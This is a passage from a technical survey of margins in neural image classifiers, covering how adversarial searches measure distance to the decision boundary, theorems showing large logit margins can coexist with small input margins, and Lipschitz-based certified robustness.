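A boundary point should have two tied logits, so the first check is how far apart they are. An absolute limit on this gap, such as 0.001, is stricter for a network with large logits than for one with small logits. Dividing the gap by the length of its gradient gives an approximate distance to the boundary. For example, a gap of 0.001 with a gradient of length 10 puts the point about 0.0001 from the boundary, which is negligible if the measured margin is 0.5.

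A small gap shows that the point is on the boundary, but not that it is the nearest boundary point. In the example with logits $x^2$ and 1, the gap is zero at both −1 and 1. A search that starts at 0.5 and ends at −1 would pass this check and report a margin of 1.5, three times the true margin of 0.5.

A second search can reveal this kind of error. Ngnawé and colleagues, who measured input margins with FAB, compared the share of images that were correctly classified with a measured $\ell_\infty$ margin above 8/255 to the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at the same perturbation size. The average difference was 1.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 0.48 for the CIFAR-100 networks. The agreement is good but covers only one perturbation size. The comparison would not detect an image with a true margin of 10/255 and a measured margin of 20/255,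 because both exceed 8/255. AutoAttack also includes a version of FAB, so the comparison mainly shows how much the other attacks add.

One can also combine searches by taking the smallest distance that any of them finds. Every successful search gives an upper bound, so this minimum is an upper bound at least as tight as the others. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) used it as the reference for comparing 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all with the same limit on the number of passes through the network. Few attacks consistently came close to it. Different implementations of the same attack sometimes gave very different results, and the team found five programming errors. Many implementations also returned the last point of the search when an earlier one had been closer. Judging a measurement therefore requires knowing the attack's implementation and settings as well as its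 name.

A search for the closest boundary point should minimise distance in the norm in which the result will be reported. Suppose the boundary is the line $3a + b = 3$ and the input is the origin. The closest point in the $\ell_2$ norm is (0.9, 0.3), which is 0.9 from the origin in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The closest point in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is (0.75, 0.75), at a distance of 0.75. Reporting the $\ell_\infty$ size of the $\ell_2$ result therefore gives a valid upper bound on the $\ell_\infty$ margin, but one that is 20 percent too large. The excess varies from image to image, so it can change how images rank by margin.

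The appropriate stopping threshold depends on the scale of the input. Some networks in Mouton's collection take pixel values between 0 and 1, and others take pixel values standardised by their mean and spread. Margins in the first group were about ten times smaller, and those networks required a stopping threshold of 0.001, while 0.01 was enough for the others.

The most misleading error is to treat a failed search as a sign of robustness. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network with projected gradient descent, an attack that raises the loss step by step within a fixed distance of the image. At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255, the network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 90.2 percent. They then divided all its logits by a million, which changes no decision and no input margin, and the same attack lowered the measured robust accuracy to 12.9 percent. With larger steps it fell to 2.5 percent,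 and FAB lowered it to 0.3 percent without any rescaling.

The network's logits were so large that the softmax probabilities were practically 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss was then so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the attack had no direction to follow. FAB avoids this problem because it uses the gradients of the logits themselves, and multiplying all logits by the same factor does not change its result.

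Long training can have a similar effect. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) trained networks far beyond the point of lowest test loss. Away from the boundary, many loss gradients came out as zero, and the fast gradient sign method became much less effective. Points with large logit margins are the most likely to look robust for this reason, so failed searches can make logit margins and input margins appear to agree when they do not.

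Some searches fail because of the data. Paiton and colleagues' search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95 percent of the images in MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but it found 50 for every image in CIFAR-10. Boundary points often lay just inside the limits on pixel values, where the optimiser had little room to move.

A failed search gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the margin. Recording the largest distance tried as the margin would treat the failed search as a measurement, while leaving out images whose searches failed would usually remove the more robust images from the sample. It is better to report how many searches failed and to repeat them with random starting points or a method based on logit differences.

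## Why a large logit or feature margin can hide a small input margin

With two classes, a simple identity links the logit margin to the input margin. Follow the straight line from an input to the nearest boundary point. The logit gap is $m(x)$ at the start and zero at the end, so

$$m(x) = \bar s(x)\, d_{\text{in}}(x),$$

where $\bar s(x)$ is the average rate at which the gap falls along the line. With more classes, the same holds for the gap to whichever class is on the other side of the boundary. A logit margin of 10 means an input margin of 10 if the gap falls by 1 per unit of distance, but only 0.1 if it falls by 100. The logits at $x$ do not reveal this rate, and several things about how networks learn can make it large.

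### Two networks with identical features

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the rate cannot be determined from the features either. Its networks output a single score whose sign decides the class, so the size of the score takes the place of the logit margin. The training set has $d$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and example $i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. The first half are positive and the second half negative.

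Both networks have one hidden ReLU unit per example. The head adds the outputs of the units for positive examples and subtracts those for negative examples. Unit $j$ computes $\text{ReLU}(2x_j/\sqrt d - 1)$ in the first network and $\text{ReLU}(x_j/\sqrt d)$ in the second. In both networks, each unit outputs 1 on its own example and 0 on all the others. The two networks therefore have the same head, and the same features and scores on every example.

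With $d = 10{,}000$, any two examples are about 141 apart, and the Euclidean margins at each example are as follows.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the score | 1 | 1 |
| Feature-space margin | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First-order estimate of the input margin | 50 | 100 |
| Input margin | At least 50 | About 1.41 |
| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |

In the first network, a unit switches on only when its coordinate passes 50, so a small perturbation affects only the unit that is already active. In the second network, all the inactive units are exactly at their thresholds. Raising the 5,000 coordinates of the opposing class by 0.02 each switches on all of their units. Each unit contributes only 0.0002, but together they cancel the score of 1. The perturbation has length $0.02\sqrt{5000}$, or about 1.41.

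The first-order estimate even ranks the networks in the wrong order. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, so the gradient at an example omits the 5,000 units that are about to switch on. A Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope everywhere, would rule out unexpectedly steep changes nearby, but the slope at one point cannot.

### What gradient descent maximises

The last row of the table matters because training tends to favour large scores relative to the size of the weights. The main result, in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019), covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters $\theta$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. A two-layer ReLU network has $L = 2$. Ji and Telgarsky (2020) extended the result.

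Suppose gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, trains such a network on two classes with the logistic or exponential loss. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, three things follow. The loss goes to zero, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of

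$$\min_\theta \tfrac12 \lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training example } i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 according to the class. Finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is the same as maximising the normalised margin, $\min_i y_i\Phi(\theta;x_i)/\lVert\theta\rVert^L$. The KKT conditions are necessary for an optimum in well-behaved problems, but here a point that satisfies them need not be even a local optimum.

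For a linear classifier without a bias, the length of the weight vector is also the slope of the score. If the weights are small and the scores are at least 1, the slope is gentle and the input margin is large. The support vector machine relies on this relationship. In a network with a hidden layer, the size of the weights and the slope are different quantities. The first network in the table needs large biases to keep its units switched off, and these biases make its weights larger but its decisions harder to change by perturbing the input. The second network therefore does better on the measure that gradient flow tends to improve.

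### Training that provably leads to fragile networks

The example does not show that training would find the second network. Vardi and colleagues prove a more general result about every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions, whatever its width. They assume $m$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly orthogonal to each other, with at least a share $c$ of them in each class. The number of examples must satisfy

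$$m \le \frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i\neq j}|x_i^\top x_j| + 1\right)} .$$

Under these assumptions, a single vector $z$, proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i$, flips the network's classification of every training example. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example brings its score to −1 or lower, and adding $z$ to any negative example brings its score to 1 or higher. The length of $z$ is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d/(c^2m)}$, while the examples are roughly $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. Vardi and colleagues construct another two-layer network, with at least one unit per example, that classifies all the examples correctly. In that network, flipping any of them requires a perturbation on the order of $\sqrt d$.

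If the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension and their inner products stay bounded, the length of the harmful perturbation does not grow with the dimension. For random examples on the sphere, the theorem allows about $\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and the perturbation's length is about $d^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that length is about 10 at $d = 10{,}000$, where $\sqrt d$ is 100.

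The proof uses the KKT conditions to write each unit's weight vector as a weighted sum of training examples. It then takes three steps, described here for a positive example.

1. Every training example has a score of exactly 1 or −1, so none has a larger logit margin than the others.
2. Subtracting $z$ does not increase the output of any unit that votes for the positive class.
3. The first part of the move brings every unit that votes for the negative class to its threshold, if it was switched off. The rest of the move raises their combined output by at least 2, which takes the score from 1 to −1.

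The perturbation is short because it is the sum of $m$ small moves, one in the direction of each training example. Their effects on the score add up, but the moves are nearly orthogonal, so their combined length grows only with the square root of $m$. The perturbed example ends up on the wrong side of the boundary with a score at least as large in magnitude as the original, so a threshold on the logit margin would not flag it.

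Vardi and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on random points with random labels, in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. They used up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem permits, and trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$. They counted an example as on the margin if its score was within 10 percent of the smallest, which included at least 92 percent of the examples. They then moved the inputs along $z$ until the network's prediction had flipped for every example on the margin. The required distance was well below $\sqrt d$ in every setting, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

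The experiment used training examples with arbitrary labels, so it does not measure robustness on new data. It does show that after long training, logit margins can be too similar to distinguish most examples, since nearly all of them had almost the same margin.

### Clusters, new images and averaged features

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi et al., 2023) extends the theorem to new examples and to training sets larger than the dimension. The data form $k$ clusters, each belonging to one class. The cluster means have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal, and the examples scatter around them with standard deviation $\sigma \le 1$ in each coordinate. The training set needs at least $k\ln^2 d$ examples, roughly enough to include every cluster.

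With high probability, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions then classifies almost all new examples correctly. Yet one fixed vector, with length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2k)}$, is enough to flip the predicted class of almost all of them, where $c$ is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of length up to $\sqrt d/8$. With tightly packed clusters, even a nearest-neighbor classifier would be accurate, and perturbations would need length of order $\sqrt d$ to make it fail.

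Frei and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier whose weight vector is $\frac1d\sum_q y_q\mu_q$, the signed sum of the cluster means $\mu_q$ divided by $d$. The classifier's scores stay bounded as $k$ grows, but its slope is of order $\sqrt{k/d}$ because it responds to all $k$ cluster directions at every input, so the distance to its boundary is of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. In the robust network, only the unit for the example's own cluster is active, so the slope is of order $1/\sqrt d$. The proof shows that the KKT networks, though nonlinear, respond to all the clusters much as the linear classifier does.

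Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, study gradient descent run for a finite number of steps on exactly orthogonal clusters, starting from very small weights and with the second layer held fixed. Each hidden unit's weight vector ends up close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres, and the network's robust accuracy is almost zero at perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$.

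Li and colleagues prove that training on finer labels, which name each example's cluster instead of only its class, makes each unit learn a single cluster centre. Adding up the cluster probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that is robust to perturbations up to the order of $\sqrt d$. Finer labels alone do not guarantee this robustness, because some networks fit them almost perfectly and are still fragile, but gradient descent does not find those networks in this setting.

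The experiments go beyond the theorem's assumptions. The proof requires $d$ to grow at least as fast as $k^{10}$, but networks trained on synthetic data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions still learned averaged features. Li and colleagues also trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to separate odd from even digits in MNIST and the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the other five. Networks trained on all ten labels had higher robust accuracy on the two-class task under projected gradient descent attacks than networks trained on two labels. These attacks can overstate robust accuracy, but the difference fits the theory on both datasets.

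### How far the two-layer results reach

The assumptions are restrictive at the size of real images. With 3,072 input values, as in CIFAR-10, Vardi and colleagues' main theorem covers at most 1,024 training examples, even if they are exactly orthogonal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which are nowhere near orthogonal. A corollary applies the limit only to the examples on the margin instead of the whole training set. Frei and colleagues' theorem requires about 1.4 million dimensions for even two orthogonal clusters when $\sigma = 1$, but 3,072 dimensions are enough for nine when $\sigma = 1/\sqrt d$. The proofs need these conditions, but networks can be fragile even when the conditions don't hold.

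Architecture also limits where the theorems apply. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) points out that a homogeneous ReLU network cannot have residual connections or biases beyond the first layer. Most modern image classifiers have at least one of these. The theorems also don't cover adversarial training, because it minimises the loss on perturbed inputs.

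The choice of activation function can reverse the conclusion. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1. A network with averaged features fails at a perturbation length of about $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters, while one with a separate unit for each cluster can hold out to about $\sqrt2/2$, half the distance between centres. For 20 clusters, the two lengths are 0.22 and 0.71. To favour separate units, they replace ReLU with a polynomial version that computes

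$$\frac{\text{ReLU}(w^\top x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}} .$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $x$. A unit that averages 12 orthogonal centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{12}$ with each of them, so with $p = 3$ its response to each centre is a twelfth of its ReLU output. A unit aligned with one centre responds to that centre as strongly as it would with ReLU.

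A year later, Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that this works for any $p$ above 2 if the clusters are tight and training starts from small, balanced weights. Gradient flow then finds a classifier whose robustness is close to $\sqrt2/2$, the most any classifier can achieve on these data without losing accuracy. The proof uses the squared loss instead of the logistic loss, so its setting differs from the earlier one in two ways.

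Their simulation with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions suggests that the activation matters more than depth. A linear classifier, a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer network and a network with the smooth tanh activation all failed to become robust, while a network with the polynomial ReLU activation ($p = 3$) came close to the optimum. This means the fragility comes from the combination of data, architecture and training, and ordinary training does not always produce it.

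Training can also reach a robust solution too slowly to be useful. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analyse a network with two ReLU units and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at zero, which gives both examples an input margin of 1, and gradient descent converges to it. But after $t$ steps, the boundary's distance from zero is still of order $1/\ln t$ for almost every starting point.

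The boundary's position is a difference between biases divided by a difference between weights. The bias difference approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the weight difference grows like $\ln t$. If the boundary's offset is exactly proportional to $1/\ln t$, the offset at step 1,000 takes until step 1,000,000 to halve. The scores on the examples also grow like $\ln t$, without limit, even though the input margin can never exceed 1. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, but their proof covers only this small network.

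These theorems all concern the overall distance between the examples and the decision boundary. They explain why a large logit margin need not mean a large input margin, but they do not prove that ranking examples by logit margin gives a different order from ranking them by input margin. In the setting of Vardi and colleagues, every training example has the same score and the same short perturbation flips them all, so there is little difference between the examples to rank.

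### Small margins in the directions that separate the classes

A network gets a large logit margin by responding strongly to features that distinguish the classes, so the logit gap also falls quickly when those features change. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, measured this by restricting DeepFool to chosen sets of input directions. The margin for each set is the length of the shortest perturbation found using only those directions.

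The first experiment used synthetic data in 100 dimensions, where one direction separates the two classes and the other 99 contain only noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified all the test data correctly. Its median margins over 1,000 examples were as follows:

| Directions available to the search | Median margin |
|---|---|
| The separating direction | 2.50 |
| The 99 noise directions | 12.36 |
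| A random three-dimensional subspace of the noise directions | 102.0 |
| A random three-dimensional subspace of the whole input space | 27.90 |

A robustness test that tried only the random directions in the last row would give a typical margin of about 28, more than ten times the distance in the separating direction. So even when the boundary is simple, random noise is a poor substitute for searching for the nearest point on it.

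In real images, nobody knows the separating directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins along spatial frequencies, which range from broad areas of light and dark (low) to fine detail (high). Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were more even, which suggests that the network also used fine detail.

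To find out whether this pattern came from the data or the architecture, they swapped the high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins largely moved to the high frequencies along with the information. In another test, they removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. The margins at those frequencies became very large, whether they trained a new network or continued training the old one for a few epochs.

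The new network lost only about 3 percentage points of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images, but the original network classified only 27.45 percent of the filtered images correctly. The original network had boundaries in the high-frequency directions, so removing high-frequency detail pushed many images across them. An image's logit margin does not show which of these directions contains the nearest boundary.

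Adversarial training on ImageNet increased the margins most at high frequencies, where they were already much larger than the perturbations used in training. The average distance to the decision boundary over many directions can therefore increase more than the input margin, which depends only on the shortest distance.

### Representations that collide or stay in place

A feature extractor can be so steep that a small change to an image moves its representation almost anywhere. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* by searching for a small pixel change that would bring a source image's hidden-layer activations close to those of an unrelated guide image. The altered images still looked like the source to a person, but their internal representations closely resembled those of the guide.

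Such a collision limits what we can infer from a feature-space margin. If a pixel change of size $r$ moves an image's features into the region of another class, the input margin is at most $r$, no matter how far apart the two representations were. The altered image can also have a large feature-space margin, because its features are close to those of an ordinary image of the guide's class, so checking the margin after the attack would not reveal the problem.

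A large input change can also leave the logit and feature-space margins unchanged, as in the first of the two networks with identical features. Raising the 9,999 zero coordinates of one of its training examples to 40 moves the input a distance of about 4,000, which is 28 times the distance between two training examples. Every hidden unit keeps the same output because none of the inactive units reaches its threshold of 50.

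Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced this effect with images in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built a classifier that loses no information between input and output, so that they could run it backwards. It outputs the logits and other numbers that don't affect the decision. They combined the logits of one image with the other numbers from a second image, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first.

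This kind of invariance makes a large input margin harder to interpret, though it does not make the margin small. The network can keep its answer after a change that should have altered it, and the input margin measures how stable the prediction is, whether or not it is still right for the changed image.

### Neural collapse

Long training can also remove differences between the features of images in the same class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* found that the features of training images in each class gather around their class average. If the collapse were complete, all training images of a class would have the same features and therefore the same logit and feature-space margins. Their input margins could still differ, because the network would map a whole region of images to one point, and some images would be nearer the edge of that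 region than others.

Suppose the logit gap between two classes is 10 throughout most of a region and falls to zero within 0.1 of the boundary. An image at distance 0.5 from the boundary and another at distance 5 then both have a logit margin of 10. On the way to the boundary, the gap falls at an average rate of 20 per unit of distance for the first image and 2 for the second, but in both cases the entire fall happens within the last 0.1.

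Incomplete collapse is less damaging to a ranking. Write the features of an image as the class average plus a deviation $r$, and suppose further training shrinks every deviation by the same factor $\epsilon$. If the runner-up class is $j$ for all the images, their logit margins are

$$m(x) = M + \epsilon\,(w_i - w_j)^\top r ,$$

where $M$ is the margin at the class average. Shrinking $\epsilon$ brings the margins closer together but leaves their order unchanged as long as $\epsilon$ is above zero. Rank correlation with the input margin would therefore stay the same if the input margins kept their order too.

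Numerical precision limits how close together logit margins can be and still be distinguished in practice. If margins between 9.5 and 10.5 shrink to between 9.995 and 10.005, they can still be distinguished in 32-bit floating point. In 16-bit floating point, numbers near 10 are about 0.008 apart, so most of the differences disappear. If the margins shrink unevenly, their order could also change before rounding changes it.

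Li and colleagues analyse networks that show a related collapse across clusters. When every unit for a class learns the average of that class's cluster centres, all those centres produce almost the same features, although they are far apart in input space. The robust alternative gives each cluster its own feature. In this setting, the representation that discards the differences within a class has the smaller input margins.

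They looked for the same pattern on CIFAR-10, in the last layers of a pretrained ResNet18, using each class's average features as its cluster centre. When the ten classes were grouped under two labels, the weights aligned about equally with all five classes in their group. With ten labels, each weight vector aligned mainly with its own class. These alignments measure how the weights combine classes, not how much the images within a class still vary.

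The 2020 work on neural collapse reports that robustness and accuracy both improve when training continues past zero training error, so collapse does not always go with fragile decisions. The robustness result concerns the average distance to the boundary, which can rise even while the differences between individual logit margins shrink. The collapse was also measured on training images, and the features of new images can vary more. How well a logit or feature margin still distinguishes between images therefore depends on how much logit margins vary within each predicted class on new images, at the numerical precision in use.

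## Turning a logit margin into a guaranteed input distance

The Lipschitz constant of the gap between two logits limits how fast that gap can shrink as the input changes. Dividing the logit margin by this constant gives a certified radius, an input distance within which the gap cannot close.

### Deriving the certificate

Write $f(x)$ for the vector of all the logits, and let $L$ be its Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, or any upper bound on it. For every input $x$ and perturbation $\delta$,

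$$\lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

Call the change in the logits $c = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$. The gap between the predicted class $i$ and a rival $j$ then changes by $c_i - c_j$. This is the inner product of $c$ with a vector that has 1 in position $i$, −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the gap changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert c\rVert_2$, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The gap starts at $m(x)$ or more, so no rival can catch up until $\sqrt2\,L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ reaches $m(x)$. Therefore

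$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L} .$$

The $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst case, in which the leading logit falls by $a$ and the rival's rises by $a$. The logit vector then moves a distance of $\sqrt2\,a$, but the gap shrinks by $2a$. A two-class network with a single output score has no second logit, so its bound is the absolute value of the score divided by $L$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the result for other norms. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant with both inputs and logits measured in $\ell_p$, then $2^{1/q}$ replaces $\sqrt2$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The factor is 2 for $\ell_\infty$ and 1 for $\ell_1$.

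A tighter version bounds each score difference directly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives every difference $f_i - f_j$ its own Lipschitz constant $L_{ij}$, which leads to

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \;\ge\; \min_{j\neq i}\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{L_{ij}} .$$

The exact $L_{ij}$ is never larger than $\sqrt2\,L$, so this bound is at least as good. For a differentiable network, $L_{ij}$ is the largest norm of the gradient of $f_i - f_j$ over all inputs. The formula is therefore the first-order estimate with this largest norm in place of the gradient norm at $x$. The first-order estimate can be too high or too low, but using the largest norm guarantees a lower bound.

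### The same bound from a feature-space margin

Let $L_h$ be the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the features by at most $L_h\lVert\delta\rVert_2$, and they must move at least $d_{\text{feat}}(x)$ before the head changes its answer. This gives

$$d_{\text{in}}(x) \;\ge\; \frac{d_{\text{feat}}(x)}{L_h} .$$

The two-feature network from the first section, with logits $10\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, has $L = 10$ and $L_h = 1$. The difference between its logits also has a Lipschitz constant of 10.

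| Input | Bound from $L$ | Direct bound | Bound from the feature-space margin | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0.3$ | 0.212 | 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.3 |
| $x = -2$ | 0.141 | 0.2 | 0.199 | 2 |

The direct bound is exact at 0.3. The bound from $L$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt2$ because it allows for one logit rising while the other falls, and in this network one of the two logits is always zero. At −2, even the direct bound is only a tenth of the true distance, because its constant must account for the steep slope on the positive side, although the path from −2 to the boundary stays outside that region. Dividing every margin by the same constant preserves their order, so these certificates still rank −2 below 0.3.

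When the only available $L$ is the product of $L_h$ and the head's constant, the feature-space bound is at least as large as the one from the logit margin. This is because the head's constant is $\lVert W\rVert$, the largest factor by which its weight matrix $W$ stretches a vector, and $\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert_2$ is at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert W\rVert$. In the example, the feature-space bound divides the gap by 10.05 instead of 14.14.

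Neither bound depends on the scale of the logits or features, provided that the constants are exact or scale with the network. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both $m(x)$ and $L$ by 10, and scaling up the features increases $d_{\text{feat}}(x)$ and $L_h$ by the same factor, so the ratios stay the same. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same number to correct a network's predicted probabilities, therefore leaves the certified radius unchanged.

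### Why multiplying layer constants gives loose bounds

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but the simplest way to get an upper bound is to bound each layer's constant separately and multiply the results. This works because the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* proves. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

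The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the other by 10. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 100.

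ReLU loosens the bounds further. The first layer of the two-feature network maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$ and has a Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt2$. The head's constant is 10, so the product is 14.1 instead of 10, and the bounds from the logit margin fall to 0.15 and 0.1. The product is too large because it is computed as if both units could be active at once, which never happens. Such errors multiply with depth, so an excess of 20 percent in each of 20 layers makes the final constant 38 times too large.

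A better method of computing $L$ cannot certify a large radius if the network's logit margin really does fall steeply near the input. Brau and colleagues plotted the logit margin around a CIFAR-10 image for a ResNet-56, a standard image network, and for a network built to have $L = 1$. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a Euclidean distance of about 0.07. That is an average fall of about 146 per unit of distance, and no valid certificate for this image can exceed 0.07. The other network had a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the ResNet's distance to the boundary. That radius requires a logit margin of only 0.34, one-thirtieth of the ResNet's.

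### Local bounds

A certificate for one input only requires a bound on the slope near that input. A local Lipschitz constant $L_r$ bounds the slope within distance $r$ of $x$. This bound may not hold farther away, so the certified radius is the smaller of $r$ and either $m(x)/(\sqrt2\,L_r)$ or its direct version.

In the two-feature network, the region within $r = 2$ of the input −2 runs from −4 to 0. The logit difference has slope 1 throughout this region, so the direct version certifies a radius of 2, which is exact. With $r = 3$ the region extends to 1, the constant returns to 10, and the certified radius drops to 0.2, so it is worth trying several values of $r$ and keeping the largest radius.

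The gain can be much larger in high dimensions. The first of the two networks with identical features in the previous section has 10,000 units, and each training example activates only one of them. Its global constant is 2 because all the units are active somewhere in the input space, so a score of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.5, although the true margin is at least 50. Within 50 of a training example, only that example's unit can be active, so the local constant is 0.02 and the certified radius rises to 50. The second network has a global constant of 1 and a certified radius of 1, compared with a true margin of 1.41. A local bound does not help there, because arbitrarily small perturbations can switch on all the units. Global certificates therefore rank the second network as more robust even though its true margin is smaller, and local certificates correct the ranking.

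*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes local bounds for fully connected networks. A global analysis must allow every ReLU unit any slope between 0 and 1. Restricting the network's input to a ball limits each unit's input to an interval. The slope is exactly 1 if that interval is entirely positive and exactly 0 if it is entirely negative, so it remains uncertain only for units whose intervals include zero.

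These slope limits enter a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem over matrices) that accounts for how successive layers combine. Solving it for a deep network all at once takes too much computation, so Xu and Sivaranjani split it into a sequence of small problems, one per layer. The computation then grows linearly with depth, and each layer's result narrows the intervals for the next. A faster variant replaces the small problems with explicit formulas.

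In their experiments, the bound approached the norm of the network's derivative at the centre of the ball as the ball shrank. But a local bound has to be computed separately for each input, while a global constant only has to be computed once.

### Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1

The alternative is to build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known and small. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Such 1-Lipschitz networks mostly use orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Because they stretch all directions equally, they remove the mismatch between layers that makes the product of layer constants a loose bound for ordinary networks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses this design to certify networks that label every pixel of an image.

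Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep the matrices orthogonal:

- A penalty in the training loss, such as the squared distance between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix, pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. It usually gets close without reaching it, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use $W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, which reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of $V$'s columns and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts $V$ freely.
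- The optimiser can move only among orthogonal matrices. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, multiply each weight matrix at every step by another matrix that is very nearly orthogonal, which let them train networks with up to two billion parameters.

Among the nonlinear parts of a network, ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it discards negative values and with them some of the differences between inputs. Designers often prefer functions that sort pairs of values or take absolute values, because these preserve the length of gradients. The attention layers of transformers are a bigger obstacle, because they multiply functions of the input by one another and so their slope has no upper limit. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) avoid this problem in *LipShiFT* by replacing attention with an operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions. Hu and colleagues also use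 shifts, in place of convolutions.

Randomised smoothing obtains a known constant without rebuilding the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input and takes a vote among the predictions. If the top two classes have vote shares $p_A$ and $p_B$, the Euclidean certified radius is

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Psi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Brau and colleagues point out that this, too, is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, which here is $2/\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. It applies to the vote, not to the original network, and holds only with high probability because the shares come from a finite sample.

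### Training for useful radii

A network with $L = 1$ provides a certificate from the start, but the certified radius may be close to zero. Certifying a Euclidean radius $\epsilon$ requires a logit margin of at least $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, so the usual target of 36/255 (about 0.14) requires a margin of about 0.2. An ordinary network could reach that margin by scaling up its logits, but this would also raise its Lipschitz constant. A 1-Lipschitz network must instead move its decision boundary away from the data or make the margin grow faster with distance from the boundary, within the Lipschitz limit.

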